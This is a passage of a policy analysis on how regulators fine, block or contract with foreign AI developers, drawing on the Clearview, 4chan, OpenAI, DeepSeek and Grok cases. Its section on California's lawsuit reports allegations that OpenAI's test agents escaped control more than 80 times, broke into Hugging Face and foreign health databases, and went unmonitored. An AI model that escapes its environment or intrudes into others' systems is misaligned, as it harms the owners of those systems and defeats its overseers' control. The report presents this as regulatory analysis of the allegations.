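The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which helps people enforce civil and commercial judgments abroad, doesn't help regulators either, because it expressly excludes "administrative matters", including regulators' fines. The EU and Britain have joined, but the United States signed in 2022 without ratifying. Even for private claims, the convention has large gaps. It excludes privacy and defamation, and it covers a judgment for physical damage only if the harmful act took place in the country whose court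 gave the judgment, or if there is another connection, such as a local branch. If an agent running in Texas damaged equipment in Brisbane, a developer could argue that the harmful act took place in Texas.

The victim could avoid this problem by suing in the developer's home courts. Even a government could sue there for its repair costs, like any other claimant, if it owned the damaged computers. It would recover its losses but couldn't punish the company this way.

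Some countries collect each other's fines by agreement. Australia and New Zealand enforce certain regulatory penalties for one another, and so do EU members. However, none of these countries hosts a frontier developer.

### From decision to collection

The regulator first has to deliver its decision in a way that a court will accept. Sending papers through treaty channels can take months. Email is quicker, but the company may argue that it never received valid notice, as the American message board 4chan did when Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, emailed it. Having a local representative who can receive the papers removes most of this difficulty.

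A fined company gets time to pay or appeal. Britain's Online Safety Act allows at least 28 days. An appeal can delay payment for years, and a company that expects to lose could move its money out of the country in the meantime.

Collecting a fine is fairly simple if the company has British assets. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) explains that the regulator asks a court to confirm the debt, and bailiffs can then seize and sell the company's property. If the company has no British assets, Ofcom often has to hire specialists or ask foreign police to find people and property abroad. Some companies make this harder by registering in places that require them to disclose very little.

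If a regulator fines a parent company in California, it can't automatically collect the money from the parent's subsidiary in Dublin, because the subsidiary is legally a separate company. But the parent owns its shares in the subsidiary, and a court may be able to seize those. A legislature can avoid the problem by making the subsidiary jointly liable from the start.

Local customers may also owe the developer money. If an Australian bank owed OpenAI A$2 million for last quarter's use of its models, a court could order the bank to pay the regulator instead. This works best with large customers who pay after they use the service. Someone who pays for a chatbot subscription in advance owes nothing, and a business that buys the model through Amazon may owe Amazon rather than the developer.

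A regulator can collect a fine from a foreign company's local representative only if the law clearly makes the representative liable. In 2021 the High Court in London held that a representative appointed under European data protection law was not liable for the foreign company's breaches. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, lets authorities hold a platform's representative liable. A law firm or small agency facing that liability would probably demand a large deposit from the platform before agreeing to represent it.

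Daily penalties add to the pressure on a company that expects to pay eventually, but do little to one that doesn't. Ofcom's first daily penalty on 4chan was £100 a day and reached its £6,000 limit after 60 days, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply to a member of the public. Wilkins (2026), in *Ofcom fines online discussion platform 4chan*, puts a second daily penalty at £500 for up to 60 days, which could add at most £30,000.

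### Yahoo, Clearview and 4chan

A French case against Yahoo was an early test of whether a country could punish a foreign internet company. In 2000, two French anti-racism groups sued Yahoo because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. That November, a Paris court gave Yahoo three months to block French users from those auctions or pay 100,000 francs (then about $13,000) a day. Yahoo banned most such items in January 2001 but denied that the French order was the reason.

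Yahoo also asked a Californian court to declare the order unenforceable. It won in 2001, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2006, partly because the French groups had never tried to collect. According to the leading opinion, any Californian court was very unlikely to make Yahoo pay. France got most of what it wanted from Yahoo, which had a French subsidiary and a reputation to protect, without collecting anything.

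Clearview AI had much less reason to cooperate. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 over its facial recognition database. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had ignored its order, and the Netherlands imposed a €30.5 million fine in September 2024. Clearview said that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable. When the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025, it accused Clearview of ignoring the EU authorities.

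Clearview did fight the £7.5 million fine that the British regulator imposed in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in its favour in October 2023 because its customers were foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025 because, as 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* explains, immunity protects the official acts of foreign states, not a private company's commercial activities. The judges sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law. That December they let Clearview take the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Even if the regulator wins every stage, it will still have to find assets it can seize.

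Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring two requests for information. In March 2026 it fined 4chan another £520,000 over age checks, the site's assessment of illegal content and its terms of service. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that when Ofcom asked for the money again in July, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster.

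4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom, as part of a foreign state, has immunity from such lawsuits (Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*), so for now 4chan can't stop Ofcom from fining it. But the judge also noted that Ofcom would probably have to come to an American court to collect, and that American courts generally don't enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. They don't have to enforce penal judgments either. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, treats these remarks as settling the matter. They weren't necessary to the decision and don't bind another judge, but they follow the usual rule on penalties, so Byrne is probably right that Ofcom can't make 4chan pay.

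### X and OpenAI

Companies with something to lose tend to challenge a fine in court instead of ignoring it. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, fined X A$610,500 in October 2023 for failing to properly answer questions about child sexual abuse material. X argued that the questions had gone to Twitter Inc., which no longer existed after merging into X Corp. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024, and X lost its appeal in July 2025. A company therefore can't always escape a regulator by reorganising, but X's argument delayed enforcement for well over a year. The commissioner had also started a separate case asking the court to impose a penalty.

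The commissioner had less success when she tried to control what X showed people in other countries. In April 2024 she ordered it to remove videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church, and X blocked them only in Australia. In May a judge refused to extend a temporary order hiding them worldwide. He thought the law's requirement of "all reasonable steps" didn't go that far, and that courts abroad would probably ignore such an order. The commissioner dropped the case in June. An order to withdraw an AI model worldwide could meet the same objection, although a duty to fix the model before selling it in Australia would not.

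Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI is the closest precedent for a frontier developer. Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judgment that annulled the fine, gives the sequence:

- On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT had a data breach, and ten days later Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data.
- On 26 January 2024 the authority opened proceedings that could lead to a fine.
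- On 15 February 2024 Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment.
- On 2 November 2024 the Italian authority imposed the fine and ordered a six-month publicity campaign.
- On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision.

Under EU data protection law, the regulator where a company has its main European office leads cases that affect several member states. The Court of Rome held that Italy should have handed its case to Ireland in February 2024, even though Italy had lawfully opened it three weeks earlier. The court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) says this procedural defeat amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That seems right for the €15 million fine, although Ireland may still look at the same conduct.

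Having a local office would have made it easier to collect the fine from OpenAI, but it also let the company make the argument that defeated the fine. A developer couldn't use this argument against the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, because only the Commission enforces them.

The Rome court dealt well with the risk that OpenAI might never pay. In March 2025 it suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI obtain a guarantee from a major bank or insurer for the full sum, payable on demand. If the authority had won, it could have collected from the guarantor without searching for OpenAI's assets. Other countries could make this a standard condition in appeals by foreign developers.

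### Can a regulator pursue the directors?

When the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview, it also said it was looking into whether the company's directors could be personally liable. Its reasoning was that directors could be liable if they knew about a violation, had the power to stop it and did not. A complaint by noyb in Austria also targets Clearview's managers, who could face arrest if they travelled to Europe.

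A director doesn't normally owe the company's fines, so holding one personally liable requires a separate legal basis. Britain's Online Safety Act provides one in limited cases. If a company names a senior manager as responsible for answering Ofcom's information requests, that manager can commit an offence by failing to prevent certain breaches of those requests. Prosecutors must still prove the individual's guilt. France prosecuted Yahoo's former chief executive, Timothy Koogle, over auctions of Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's site, but French courts acquitted him.

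The threat of arrest mostly affects people who travel. French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, when his plane landed near Paris in August 2024, much as Turkish police waited for the *Lotus* to reach Constantinople. Extradition is much less likely, because it usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Using arrests too freely could also discourage executives from coming to answer questions. OpenAI's Jason Kwon flew to Sydney to answer questions about the Medicare breach, and he might have stayed in California if he had expected an arrest.

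Foreign courts would be more likely to enforce a law that made directors compensate victims than one that fined directors, for the same reason that Huntington could collect from Attrill. But it would be difficult to prove that one executive caused a particular accident with an AI model.

### Who pays?

Nearly all the money Ofcom collects in fines comes from companies that can't easily leave Britain. In the year to March 2026, it issued penalties of £47.2 million across all the industries it regulates and received £47.1 million, according to its *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts* (2026). Postal and telecoms companies paid almost 97% of the money received, while online safety fines brought in only £1.1 million.

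The record under the Online Safety Act is much worse. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that companies had paid two of the eleven fines so far. Four of the sites had blocked British users and three were carrying on unchanged, according to the account quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Many of these companies are small or hard to trace. Ofcom separately counted £6.1 million in fines, up to June, on nine companies that were based abroad or didn't state their location.

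Enforcement can also succeed by getting companies to comply, whether or not they pay. Ofcom (2026) announced in September that a pornography site had introduced age checks as it received a £730,000 fine. Even Byrne writes that only four of about 200 American platforms contacted by Ofcom refused to cooperate, all of them his clients. Open refusal therefore seems rare, although some of the others may have ignored the letters.

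| Company and country | What it had there or nearby | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, France | A subsidiary and French users | Changed its auctions but never paid |
| Clearview, EU | No office or customers, by its own account | Ignored the fines |
| 4chan, Britain | British users, but no staff or property | Refused to pay |
| X, Australia | Users and advertisers | Fought in court |
| OpenAI, Italy | Paying users, and an office in Ireland | Guaranteed the full sum, appealed and won |
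| Reddit, Britain | Users, advertisers and an office | Appealed, then accepted the fine |

Reddit must pay a £14.47 million fine for failing to protect children's data after withdrawing its appeal in December 2026 (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). A long dispute in a country where it sells advertising would have cost Reddit much more than the fine. Having a local office or local revenue doesn't guarantee that a company will pay, but a company with both has more to lose by refusing, especially if it plans to grow in that country.

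A company that cares only about money will pay a fine F if F < A + V, where A is what the regulator can seize and V, as before, is the yearly profit the company would lose by leaving the market. For Clearview in Europe, A and V were both close to zero. In the earlier small-country example, A was $20 million and V was $400 million, so the developer would pay any fine below $420 million to stay.

But V matters only if refusing to pay puts the company's market access at risk, and often it doesn't. Ofcom can't ask a court to block a site over an unpaid fine unless there is also a continuing breach of the Act. A company could therefore correct the breach, leave the fine unpaid and go on serving British users. In the small country, a developer in that position would pay no more than $20 million. A legislature could close this gap by requiring companies to pay final fines as a condition of selling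 in its country.

### Are AI developers more like Reddit or 4chan?

In most large markets, OpenAI and Anthropic are much more like Reddit. They sell to banks and governments, have Irish subsidiaries, and want to expand. An unpaid fine would be awkward for a company that had to disclose it to investors. If the European Commission fined either of them, even near the AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover, the company would probably appeal and pay if it lost.

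The Commission should worry more about losing that appeal than about collecting the money. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine on Amazon. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court agreed Amazon had broken the law but faulted the regulator for not assessing whether Amazon had been negligent. The AI Act also requires negligence or intent for a fine, so the Commission could lose a case about an escaped agent in the same way.

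Big developers may be less willing to pay fines in smaller countries. A developer with no office in Kenya might pay a modest fine to protect its business there, but a fine much larger than its Kenyan profits would give it a reason to leave. Some developers may reject a regulator's authority altogether. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the companies behind it replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them.

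A country could require foreign developers to provide a bank guarantee before they start selling, so that the regulator could collect a final fine from a local bank without asking an American court for help. The Rome court required such a guarantee from OpenAI during its appeal. At an assumed fee of 1%, a $100 million guarantee would cost $1 million a year, a small part of the $400 million profit in the earlier example. In a very small market, though, some developers might leave rather than provide a guarantee.

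## Can a country cut off a foreign model?

A regulator that can't collect a fine may still be able to cut a developer off from its customers. It doesn't need a foreign court, because a model usually reaches its users through other companies, many of which have staff, licences or bank accounts in the regulating country.

### Who can stop access

The times in the table are rough. Those for cloud resellers and payment firms are guesses, because no government seems to have used either against a frontier model yet.

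| Who stops access | How quickly | How users get round it | Harmless uses that also stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | A day or two, once it agrees | Appear to connect from another country | All ordinary use by residents |
| App stores | Days, once they agree | Keep an installed copy, or use the website | New downloads by anyone |
| Cloud resellers | Days to switch off, months for customers to adapt | Buy through a company abroad | Every local product built on the model |
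| Internet providers | Hours or days, if the law allows it | Change a setting or connect through another country | Everything else on the blocked site |
| Payment firms | Days or weeks | Use the free version or a foreign card | Paid work by individuals and small firms |
| Public bodies | Days for a device ban, longer for a contract | Staff use their own phones | Useful work in schools, hospitals and ministries |

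The developer is best placed to cut off a country, because its servers can block connections that seem to come from there. If the developer refuses, the regulator has to rely on the other companies in the table. The European Commission would have to do the same if a developer defied an order to withdraw a model.

App stores are easy to find and have a lot to lose. In 2025 Berlin's data protection authority reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify a hosting service of illegal content. The regulator didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, but two American companies got to decide whether to remove the app. In *DeepSeek One Year Later*, Christakis and Raj (2026) see both promise and risk in this method.

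Cloud companies already have much of the technology they would need to cut off a foreign model. Ansari examined twenty ways of governing models in use and found that fifteen use technology that commercial providers already run. These methods are dependable only when the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't very skilled. A reseller can also switch a model off more easily than its customers can replace it. A bank whose fraud checks depend on the model, for example, would need time to test another one.

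Payment firms can put pressure on a company without blocking access to its service. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments on Pornhub after a newspaper reported videos of abuse there, and within days the site removed millions of videos from unverified users. Losing card payments would put similar pressure on an AI developer with many paying subscribers, but not on one that gives its model away.

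### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, ten days after ChatGPT had a data breach, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It used Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets a regulator limit or ban data processing. The Garante's reasons, listed in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023), were that OpenAI hadn't told people it was using their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, gave inaccurate information about people and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI itself then blocked Italian users.

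The two sides met by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures. The regulator said it would suspend the ban once OpenAI had carried out seven of them, and gave it until 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it trained on personal data and let people object to this use. It had to correct false information about people, or erase their data if correction was technically impossible. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and ask people in Italy to state their age. Access returned on 28 April, 29 days after the regulator ordered the ban.

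Several of these measures had to cover only people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI applied some of them more widely. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that it gave the new information to people across Europe and, in some cases, beyond. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* mentions a form that let all European users keep their chats out of training. These opt-outs could slightly change the training data for later models, but OpenAI didn't have to retrain the existing one.

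The Garante had much less leverage over OpenAI once the service was back. One of the two remaining measures was a publicity campaign, due by 15 May. The Garante later accused OpenAI of never running it, and Tribunale di Roma lists this among the violations behind the €15 million fine, which the court annulled. A regulator that wants a measure carried out should probably make it a condition of lifting the ban.

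### DeepSeek in Italy and elsewhere

DeepSeek had much less interest in returning. The Garante sent it questions on 28 January 2025. The next day the company said that European law did not apply to it and that it had removed its app from Italian stores. On 30 January the regulator imposed an immediate ban under the same article of the GDPR, this time without an end date. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) cites a privacy policy available only in English, the storage of data in China and the lack of a European representative, among other breaches.

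The app had gone from the stores, but Reuters found that it still seemed to work for Italians who had already downloaded it, and anyone could still open the website. To stop that, the Garante needed internet providers to block access. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reports that the Garante wrote to an association of mostly smaller providers to point out the violation. It couldn't order them to block the site, because Italian law allowed such orders against illegal betting and pirated football but not against breaches of privacy. The providers offered to talk but didn't block the site.

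A different Italian authority had more success by negotiating with DeepSeek, which was already banned from processing Italians' data. In April 2025 the competition and consumer regulator, AGCM, opened a case about DeepSeek's warnings that its answers might be false. DeepSeek attended a hearing in September and offered to display warnings in Italian and translate its terms of use. AGCM (2025) accepted the offer in December and noted that DeepSeek had never before adapted its site for a single country. The warnings were in place by April 2026, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026).

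While AGCM's case was still open, the communications regulator, AGCom, claimed that DeepSeek was its responsibility. GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* explains that AGCom considered the chatbot an intermediary service under the Digital Services Act, and that AGCM disagreed. The dispute mattered for blocking because the Garante had hoped AGCom would help with it. A country that wants the power to block models should decide in advance which authority can order a block and who can be ordered to carry it out.

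The Italian ban was still in force in January 2026, according to Christakis and Raj. The Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), published that July, refers to the order but doesn't mention lifting it. DeepSeek appointed a European representative in late May 2025, but many other European regulators were investigating it by then, so the Italian ban may not have been the reason.

In South Korea, by contrast, DeepSeek fixed the problems the privacy regulator had raised and resumed its service within ten weeks. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's tough enforcement record and partly to DeepSeek's commercial interests. Italy also had a tough record, having banned ChatGPT, so I put more weight on the commercial interests.

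Many governments took the narrower step of barring DeepSeek from official devices. They include Australia, Taiwan, Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and South Korea itself. Their main worry was that Chinese intelligence services might obtain the data. A government can impose such a ban quickly because it is instructing its own staff, but everyone else can still use the app.

DeepSeek's worldwide downloads rose 960% in the nine months after it released its R1 model in January 2025. It had 89% of the market in China, 43% in Russia and between 11% and 18% in parts of Africa. Its share stayed low in the West, which Christakis and Raj credit to regulators. Regulation may be part of the reason, but private use remained legal in most Western countries, and people there already had ChatGPT.

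### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia and Malaysia did not need xAI's agreement to block its chatbot Grok. Indonesia cut off access on 10 January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexual images of women and children without their consent. Malaysia followed the next day. Berry (2026), in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*, describes them as the first countries to block it. Indonesia relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation about prohibited content on online services, and Malaysia on its communications law.

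Indonesia and Malaysia had internet providers block lookups of Grok's address. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reports that users got around this almost immediately by changing a setting or connecting through another country. Grok was also built into X, the social network that belongs to the same group, so a complete block would have had to cover at least part of a network that people mostly use for other things.

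The company still responded to the blocks. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that Malaysia and the Philippines, which had also imposed a block, restored access within about two weeks of the first blocks. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after 22 days. RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) says that X gave the ministry a written commitment to improve the service and prevent misuse, and that the ministry reserved the right to suspend Grok again.

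xAI also told the Philippines that it would modify Grok for the local market and exclude all pornographic content, according to Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*. X had meanwhile announced in mid-January that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for users everywhere. The Asian blocks can't take all the credit for that, because California's attorney general was investigating xAI and several other governments were threatening action.

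The promises may have achieved little. In February, Brazilian authorities concluded that X's corrective measures were insufficient (Sun, 2026, *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)*). Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generator had violated privacy law. Indonesia and Malaysia could check the public version of Grok themselves, but they restored access based on commitments, which a company can break more easily than a technical restriction.

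### Do bans move faster than fines?

"Bans move faster than fines" is one of the ten patterns Sun identifies in AI enforcement. Italy's regulator followed this pattern with OpenAI, imposing a ban 10 days after the data breach and a fine 593 days after it. A regulator can impose a temporary ban based on preliminary evidence and hear the company's side afterwards. Before it can fine the company, it has to investigate, set out its accusations and wait for a defence.

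But a ban issued quickly may still take a long time to work. The Garante banned DeepSeek within two days, yet Italians could still use the website months later. The bans on ChatGPT and Grok worked because the companies wanted to return and could meet the regulators' demands within weeks. A ban is also a poor punishment for past conduct, since the regulator has to lift it once the company complies.

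None of these bans is known to have made a developer retrain a model. They mostly led to notices, forms, filters and promises, which applied to one country, a whole region or all users. The clearest promise to change a model came from AGCM's case against DeepSeek, which involved no ban. DeepSeek committed to filtering its training data more carefully and reducing false answers through further training. These changes would benefit users everywhere, but the company set no target, and it had told the regulator that it was already improving its data.

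A local version of a model can be enough when the harm is local. If Grok refuses to undress people in pictures for users in Manila, the refusal protects some people there. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but only when the user is in Manila, the refusal does much less good because the attacker could be anywhere.

### Downloaded weights and foreign agents

The ban on DeepSeek's service had no effect on copies of its models. DeepSeek publishes the weights, so an Italian company can run a model on its own computers without sending anything to China. This solves much of the problem for a privacy regulator, but makes it worse for a regulator worried about what the model can help people do, because nobody outside the company can watch how people use the model or switch it off.

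A country can still enforce its rules against the businesses that distribute the weights. Hugging Face, the largest host of open-weight models, is an American company with staff in Paris, so French officials could at least serve it with an order there. Cloud companies also rent out ready-to-use copies of popular open-weight models, and they would probably remove one if a large market banned it. Most businesses would then stop using the model, since few want to build a product on a banned model.

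Making a host remove an open-weight model wouldn't delete the copies people already had, and the host would struggle to recognise every altered version uploaded under a new name. Some researchers whose work Ansari reviews argue that restricting open-weight models without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. That claim is probably too strong for casual misuse, which falls when a model is harder to find, but it is about right for a criminal group with its own computers.

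Blocking is even less effective against agents that attack from abroad. If Australia had blocked ChatGPT in 2026, Australians would have had trouble reaching OpenAI's servers, but an agent running on those servers could still have reached the Medicare website. The website's operators could have blocked addresses they knew belonged to OpenAI, but that would have stopped the agent only if it used one of them. It might also have blocked useful services, such as a chatbot looking up health statistics for a patient.

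A long block can even make such attacks harder to deal with, because a developer that has already lost its customers in a country has little more to lose there. Safety duties that apply only to companies selling in that market may also lapse.

### What the blocking country loses

Italy's ban on ChatGPT gives some evidence of what a country loses by blocking a model, but the evidence is mixed. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. In 2023 they found that Italians' output on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round blocks also rose. Their analysis of a larger group the next year found that less experienced programmers briefly did more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones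 became less productive at routine tasks. Both studies cover a time when models could do far less than they can now.

The cost of blocking a foreign model today depends heavily on whether people can switch to another one. Suppose a million workers in a small country each save an hour a week by using one company's model, and an hour is worth $40. Blocking the model would cost the country $40 million a week. The developer in the earlier small-country example would lose $400 million a year in profit, or about $8 million a week, so the country would lose about five times as much as the company it was trying to pressure. If workers could switch to a rival's model that saved them 80% as much time, the country would lose $8 million a week, about the same as the developer.

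A country can credibly threaten to block one of several developers, but usually not all of them at once. Blocking one gives the remaining developers more customers and bargaining power. Christakis and Raj make this point about Europe, where action against DeepSeek may have deepened dependence on American AI.

Blocking a foreign model is a particular problem for cyber defence because it affects defenders more than attackers. A criminal can get around the block with a foreign connection or use an open-weight model instead, but a hospital's security team will normally obey the law. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and financial authorities in Britain and Japan responded within weeks. A country that cut itself off from such a model would have to repair its systems without it, while attackers elsewhere might have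 something similar. It could exempt approved security teams if the developer was still willing to serve them.

Public services need the most notice. If a benefits office has built its case-handling on one model, cutting off that model overnight could delay payments to people uninvolved in the dispute. A government could begin by stopping new contracts and sign-ups, then give existing users several months to move to another model. This would put less immediate pressure on the developer, but the threat of a cutoff would be more believable because carrying it out would do less harm at home.

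### Conditions for public contracts

A government can also restrict what its own agencies buy and use without restricting private users. The US state of Kansas forbids state agencies to use "AI platforms of concern", including DeepSeek. Indiana's milder Senate Bill 256 requires state and local technology contracts to include security conditions, Sun reports. A supplier that meets the conditions can keep selling to those governments.

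A national government could copy Indiana's method and also require a frontier developer to report any intrusion by its agents into public systems, keep the agents' logs, let the national AI safety institute test the model, and give several months' notice before withdrawing it. Ministries would also need a tested replacement, because the developer couldn't guarantee this notice if its home government ordered it to cut foreigners off, as the United States briefly did with Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026.

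Contracts have an advantage over fines when the developer has no local assets. A ministry that sues for breach of contract is claiming compensation like any other customer, so a Californian court could enforce a judgment in its favour. The ministry would have to prove its loss or have agreed a reasonable sum in the contract, since courts may refuse to enforce a sum that amounts to a punishment.

What a government can demand is limited by how much its contracts are worth to the developer. If they brought the developer $10 million a year in profit, it would probably accept a reporting duty that cost $5 million but would refuse to delay its releases worldwide. Several ministries buying together would have more influence than each negotiating alone. They would also have to require resellers to pass the conditions on to the developer, because a ministry that buys a model through Amazon may have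 no contract with the developer at all.

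## How do the developers' home governments help or hinder foreign regulators?

The government of a developer's home country can question the developer's engineers, demand its records and stop a release, none of which a foreign regulator can do alone. When the government uses those powers to make a model safer, people in other countries benefit too. But it can also punish countries that try to regulate its companies, or order those companies to deny foreigners access. US state and federal governments have done all of this since the start of 2025.

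### State laws in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 gives the state information that foreign regulators lack. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models every three months. These assessments cover unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. The law also forbids developers from lying about such risks or about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

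Most of this information stays in California. Developers submit the summaries confidentially, and the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that officials may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The law doesn't mention foreign regulators. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous totals every year. Australian officials will see how many incidents developers reported, but not whether any affected Australia.

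New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. Unlike California's law, it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules without new legislation (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The department already supervises the New York branches of foreign banks, so it is used to dealing with regulators abroad. It might therefore be a better partner for foreign regulators than California's Office of Emergency Services.

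The fines under New York's RAISE Act are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's revenue is currently about $80 billion a year, so it takes in $1 million roughly every seven minutes. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act, so a foreign victim can't use it to claim compensation.

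### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two much older laws, against unfair competition and public nuisance. California had already said that the hack fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, so foreign regulators could learn from the suit that a general law can cover an accident that lawmakers didn't foresee when they wrote an AI law.

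The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about how closely it monitored these tests. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI may answer that its precautions were normal for the industry. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR and other evaluators have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test.

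According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The European Commission was still asking OpenAI how many incidents there had been when California published that number. The complaint also mentions intrusions into foreign government databases that held health information, so the court may examine what happened in Australia.

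Even California has struggled to get information out of OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information at the end of September. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Distance is therefore only part of a foreign regulator's problem. But a judge in California's lawsuit can now order OpenAI to produce evidence, and if the company refuses, it has offices and bank accounts nearby that a court could act against.

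If California wins a court order requiring OpenAI to secure its test environments, the order will protect computers in Sydney as well as San Francisco. Foreign regulators will also be able to read any evidence the court makes public.

Foreign regulators can also ask an American court for evidence themselves. A federal statute, section 1782 of title 28, lets a court order a person or company in its district to provide evidence for a foreign proceeding. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that such a proceeding could include a competition case before the European Commission. But the judge has discretion to refuse, and the request in that case eventually failed. The Commission had told the Supreme Court that it didn't want the documents. An Australian regulator that was already suing OpenAI and wanted particular logs would probably have a better chance.

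Bonta has some support from other states. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that has also demanded answers. Pennsylvania's attorney general is a Republican, so concern about the break-ins extends beyond Democratic states such as California.

#### Could federal law displace the state laws?

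Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reports that on 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Congress would have to override it or a court strike it down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

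The order didn't stop New York from completing its law or California from suing OpenAI. But if Congress overrode the state laws and nothing replaced California's requirement to publish a safety framework, other countries would lose the benefit of that requirement too. A developer would then have to decide whether to write a framework for Australia and Europe alone. A federal law with similar duties would avoid this and might let the US government share reports with its allies. California's lawsuit might survive either way, since it relies on general laws that a ban on state AI rules might not cover.

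### China's rules for its own developers

China regulates its developers more strictly than the United States does, but mostly to control what the Chinese public sees. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers certain generative AI services to the public in China. The rules don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so they wouldn't cover a laboratory that tested a dangerous agent internally or offered a model only to foreigners.

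Foreign regulators get little from China's registration system because the authorities publish lists of registered services but not the assessments behind them. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or enforcement bodies without official approval. If Italy's data protection authority demanded DeepSeek's training records, the company might need Beijing's permission to hand them over.

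### Tariffs, visa bans and shielding laws

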